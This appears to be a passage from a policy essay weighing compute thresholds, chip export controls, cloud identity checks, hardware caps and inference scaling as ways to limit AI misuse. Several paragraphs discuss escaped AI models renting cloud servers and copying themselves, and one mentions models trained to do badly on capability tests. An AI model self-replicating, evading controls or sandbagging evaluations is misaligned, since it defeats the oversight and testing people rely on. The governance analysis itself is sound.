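Developers can count the additions and multiplications used to train a model, called floating-point operations (FLOP). The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, combines a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a test of the company's revenue. A Biden-era US order also used 10²⁶ (Ord, 2025, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*), but the government has since rescinded it.

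The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 delayed the rules for many high-risk systems but gave the EU's AI Office a larger role in enforcement (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

Crossing a computing-power threshold brings a model more scrutiny but doesn't make it illegal. The scrutiny might lead a developer to add safeguards or keep the parameters private. Thresholds could therefore reduce the help that future models give with biological weapons or network attacks, but they have no effect on copies of models that people already have.

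Some of the open-weight models that people run at home may fall below the European threshold. A common estimate is:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

The table assumes 30 trillion training tokens for every model.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Estimated training FLOP | Tokens needed to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | At most 27 billion | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 62 trillion |
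| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 52 trillion |
| GLM-5.1 | 40 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ | 42 trillion |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 95 billion | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 18 trillion |

On that assumption, only the largest model crosses the European threshold, and none comes near California's. The true figures could be higher because the estimate excludes the reinforcement learning that follows the main training run.

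Specialised biological models can be much smaller. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) puts the training of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, at 10²⁰ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the European threshold.

### Export controls on chips

US export controls restrict how fast an exported chip may be and who may receive it. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) measures speed as total processing performance (TPP), roughly a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation.

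From 2022, BIS refused licences to export high-end AI chips to China by default. Since January 2026 it has considered applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). BIS gives Nvidia's H200 as an example. The chips in the rack that Epoch AI analysed exceed the bandwidth limit, at 8,000 gigabytes per second each.

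Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries. In November, BIS (2026) issued a rule to stop them from getting around the controls this way. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Linked data centres count as one. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for some American companies. It took effect on 19 November, but BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.

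Twelve million TPP equals 571 chips at the January limit. If each generated tokens only a quarter as fast as a chip in Epoch AI's rack, together they would produce about 800,000 per second. Reading 1,000 tokens a day from each of 100 million people takes about 1.2 million tokens per second, so a company could rent two-thirds of the capacity needed for that without reaching the threshold.

The controls are a bigger obstacle to more demanding surveillance. If a strong model reread everyone's last 30 days of messages every day, it would have to process about 35 million tokens per second, which would take 87 of Epoch AI's racks. Export controls could also slow a foreign developer that wanted to train a frontier model or run thousands of research agents, but they wouldn't affect someone who already owns a suitable home computer.

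Smuggling weakens the controls. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some way to tell whether exported chips had gone to a forbidden destination, such as inspections or signals that reveal a chip's location. The semiconductor industry's trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But one of the bill's sponsors, Representative Bill Foster, says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

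In November, Congress was still negotiating over whether to include the bill in the annual defence act. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the version a House committee passed in March because it allows "periodic" inspections, which smugglers could prepare for, and gives the government up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about inspections doesn't require it. Even a perfect location check would not show what a chip was computing.

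### Checks by cloud providers

Customer checks restrict anonymous access to rented computers. Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer* describes a US proposal that would make cloud companies verify the identities of foreign customers, hold foreign resellers to the same standard, and report some transactions that involve training large models. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* was still a proposal in March 2025. Part of it would carry out a Biden-era order that the government has since rescinded, and the rest relies on a 2021 order about cyberattacks.

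Identity checks could hinder an escaped AI system more than most human criminals. In AISI's replication tests, models could rent cloud computers but struggled to pass identity checks, which a criminal gang can get around with a front company or a stolen identity. The reporting duty covers training, so it wouldn't apply to most of the threats covered here, such as an attacker who rents a server to run GLM-5.2.

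Providers could also watch for unusually heavy use, which might expose a very large spam or surveillance operation. But a customer can split inference among several providers far more easily than a training run. Ord expects customer checks, data-centre monitoring and export controls to become less effective if more of AI's capability comes from inference.

### Caps on privately held hardware

A cap on private hardware would limit the total computing power one owner could have. The US and European rules described above contain no such cap, and a recent US rule treated even large private purchases as low risk. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which exempted shipments of up to 26.9 million TPP a year to any one recipient. That is nearly 1,300 chips at the current limit for China. BIS said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the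 rule, and rescinded most of it in November 2026, including a control on exporting model weights.

A cap would have to be more than a thousand times lower to stop the campaigns that Puri simulated. Ten of Nvidia's old V100 chips, with a combined TPP of about 20,000, were enough for all of them.

Even a cap that low might miss slow hardware. Sleeping Robots' workstation ran GLM-5.2 on its main processor and left its graphics chip idle, so a limit on AI chips alone would not have changed its speed. To prevent such use, a cap would have to cover ordinary processors, memory and solid-state drives. It would also have to cover machines people already own, and enforcing that would mean finding them.

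A cap on chips and computing power could stop a private group from building a large cluster to send spam, commit fraud or run many copies of an AI agent. It would make almost no difference to a trained biologist who asks an AI model five questions a week.

### Why lower limits would hit ordinary users

Puri argues that policies aimed at large amounts of computing miss threats that need little of it. The simulated campaigns used models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which fall below the EU threshold and fit on chips that export controls don't restrict. Puri also argues that limits low enough to stop the campaigns would stop common business and research tasks, which use more computing.

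To support this, Puri estimated the total computing for five legitimate tasks. Puri also gives totals for the campaigns that run over a fixed period. For the two text campaigns, the table instead uses a rough calculation from Puri's ranges for message length, message count and model size. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the total is:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens written

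| Work | Trillions of operations |
|---|---|
| Training a system that recommends advertisements | 1 million–10 million |
| Predicting the structures of 559 proteins | 100,000–1 million |
| Social media campaign (calculated) | 10,000–600,000 |
| Phishing campaign (calculated) | 1,000–750,000 |
| Recognising objects for four hours of driving | 10,000–100,000 |
| Screening a company's email for phishing for a day | 100–1,000 |
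| Transcribing a day's calls at a 20-person call centre | 10–100 |

These figures don't support the claim that every legitimate task needs more computing power than every campaign, because the call centre and the email filter need less than either text campaign. The email estimate also has an arithmetic error. If 1,000 employees each receive 100 emails of 100 tokens, together they receive 10 million tokens, not 800,000. Correcting this raises the estimate to about 10,000 trillion operations, which barely reaches the bottom of the range for the social media campaign.

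A limit on computing low enough to block the largest social media campaigns would also block many studies of protein structure. An Nvidia V100 chip can perform up to 125 trillion operations per second, so at a tenth of its top speed it would finish the computing for the largest campaign in about 13 hours. A regulator could hardly prohibit that much computing without prohibiting ordinary office work.

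Puri accepts that limits on computing still help where harm grows with scale, and gives mass surveillance and drone swarms as examples. This is more true of surveillance than of drones. Having a frontier model reread everyone's messages takes dozens of racks, and a government that can't get them has to use weaker models or watch fewer people. Drone guidance runs on modules that cost about $70 to $1,500 each, so controls on data-centre chips would barely affect it. A limit on drones would have to cover cheap vision hardware, which ordinary cameras and cars also use.

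Scale also matters less than it may seem for some other threats, since one successful biological attack could be a catastrophe. Puri makes the same point with the Brexit accounts, but they are a weaker example because their influence is doubtful.

### If capability comes from inference

Ord reached a different conclusion about open-weight models in the February 2025 essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*. He reasoned that if developers stopped making models much larger than GPT-4 and improved them mainly by using more computing for each answer, anyone who stole or downloaded the weights would still have to pay for that computing. Stolen weights would then be worth less, and open-weight models would be less useful and less dangerous.

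Fewer copies could also run at once. If each task took 100 times as much inference, the same chips could handle only 1% as many tasks. That would weaken any threat that depends on many copies, such as automated research or an escaped model that needs to spread. In the earlier example, a copy running at 4 tokens per second made seven new copies before it was shut down. If making each new copy took ten times as many tokens, it would make only 0.7 on average, and the population would shrink.

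The essay offers a rule of thumb for comparing computing used in training with computing used for answers. It counts in orders of magnitude, where one order is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of inference

Earlier research found that ten times the inference was often worth about three to ten times the pre-training, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict text. Based on this, Ord adds 0.7 to the exponent of the training compute for each tenfold increase in inference. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference would have an effective total of 10²⁶·⁸ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), which Ord rounds to 10²⁷. A model well below the European threshold could thus perform like one far above it.

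On slow hardware, generating ten times as many tokens takes ten times as long. The table starts from a 1,000-token answer and uses a speed of 0.42 tokens per second, the workstation's best with GLM-5.2.

| Inference | Tokens per answer | Wait | Equivalent increase in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1,000 | 40 minutes | None |
| 10 times | 10,000 | 6.6 hours | 5 times |
| 100 times | 100,000 | 2.8 days | 25 times |
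| 1,000 times | 1 million | 28 days | 126 times |
| 10,000 times | 10 million | 9 months | 631 times |

By this rule, a model trained with a tenth of the EU's threshold would match one at the threshold if it wrote 27 times as much, which would take about 18 hours. But current open-weight models already reason at length, so they already have part of this gain. Performance also often stops improving after inference grows by a few orders of magnitude, and the rule doesn't include that limit. In the 2025 essay, Ord warns that a GPT-4-level model might be unable to make good use of 100,000 times the computing power.

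The evidence for the argument from 2026 models is mixed. AISI's cyber tests showed that extra inference clearly helps, but the weights matter too. With the same token budget on AISI's simulated network, Kimi K3 got further than GLM-5.2, and the best American models got much further than either. These results can't be used to test the 0.7 figure without reliable estimates of how much computing went into training each model.

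Developers have also reduced the amount of inference models need. GPT-5.2 matched o4-mini's score on hard mathematics problems with about an eighth of the tokens. That fits another possibility Ord discusses, in which developers use heavy inference during training and then teach a new model to give equally good answers without it. Someone who downloads such a model gets much of the benefit without the long wait. Models have also grown. The largest open-weight models now have 2.4 to 2.8 trillion parameters, compared with Ord's rough figure of one trillion for GPT-4.

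Ord weakened his claims in the revised version from October 2025. He wrote that heavy inference would only "somewhat" reduce the importance of open and stolen weights, and he added an exception for people who need just a few very good answers, for example about chemical or biological weapons. They could spend heavily on each answer, so more models would be good enough for their purpose. Heavy inference need not be expensive, though. A full 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI $1.19.

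The exception covers most of the threats that work on slow hardware. Ord's argument remains strong for someone who wants to serve millions of users or run thousands of agents.

It also creates a problem for regulators, because a threshold that counted inference would depend partly on how people used a model. Ord suggests adding a lower training threshold for models designed to reason at length, or judging models by what they can do with plenty of inference. The EU's AI Office can already designate a model by its capabilities, but California's law doesn't allow this.

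### Cheaper training helps everyone

A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training becomes more efficient. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They say such improvements have an access effect, meaning that more people can afford to reach a given level of performance, and a performance effect, meaning that the same spending buys a better model.

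If efficiency tripled every year, a capability that first cost $100 million to train would cost about $1.2 million four years later, which many more organisations could afford. A leading company that still spent $100 million would by then get training that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start. The leaders would therefore usually discover dangerous capabilities first, and could use the time before others caught up to warn governments and build defences.

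How much that lead protects people depends on the threat. Some tasks have what Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling, beyond which a better model is no more useful. Short phishing emails may be close to that ceiling, since small models already write them well enough to get clicks. In contests such as attacking and defending a network, even a small advantage over the opponent can matter, so a leader's better model remains valuable.

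In the model, people can use only what they train themselves. Open-weight releases break that assumption, because one developer pays for the training and everyone else gets the result at once. Pilz and colleagues warn that publishing weights spreads a capability irreversibly. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier, so there is far less time to prepare than if every user had to wait for training to become cheap.

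### Defences that don't depend on the model's speed

Some defences act on what a person has to do after getting the model's answer. For example, companies that make DNA to order can check both the sequence and the customer before shipping, which works equally well however long the model took to answer. Pilz and colleagues suggest this kind of screening, along with controls on laboratory equipment, to prevent biological attacks even when the necessary knowledge is widely available.

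Active Site estimated that AI made novices 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a laboratory task, which gives a rough idea of how effective the screening would have to be. If AI increased the chance of a whole attack succeeding by that much, screening that stopped 30% of attempts would cancel out the increase. But if AI helped that much at each of six stages, the overall chance of success would rise about eightfold, and screening would have to stop 88% of attempts. It would also have to cover nearly all suppliers, because buyers could otherwise use those that didn't screen.

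How well patching protects an organisation depends more on the attacker's speed. An installed fix stops fast and slow attackers alike, but if the organisation takes a day to install it, a fast attacker is more likely than a slow one to get in first.

Payment delays don't depend on the model's speed at all. They also work against human callers, whom a limit on chips would leave unaffected.

Puri considers testing models for dangerous abilities, filtering their output and adding watermarks that identify AI-made text or speech. But a dishonest developer can train a model to do badly on the tests, and a fraudulent phone script is hard to filter because it can look much like an ordinary sales call. Puri also favours making society more resilient, for example by protecting the materials and data that particular attacks require. Finding and securing them all would take money and cooperation across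 many industries.

Better-funded defenders can use their extra computing power to find flaws, detect fraud or search records for signs of a rogue AI system. But Pilz and colleagues point out that some technologies favour attackers even when the defender has the better model. Puri gives the example of a vaccine, which people still have to manufacture and distribute no matter how quickly an AI designs it.
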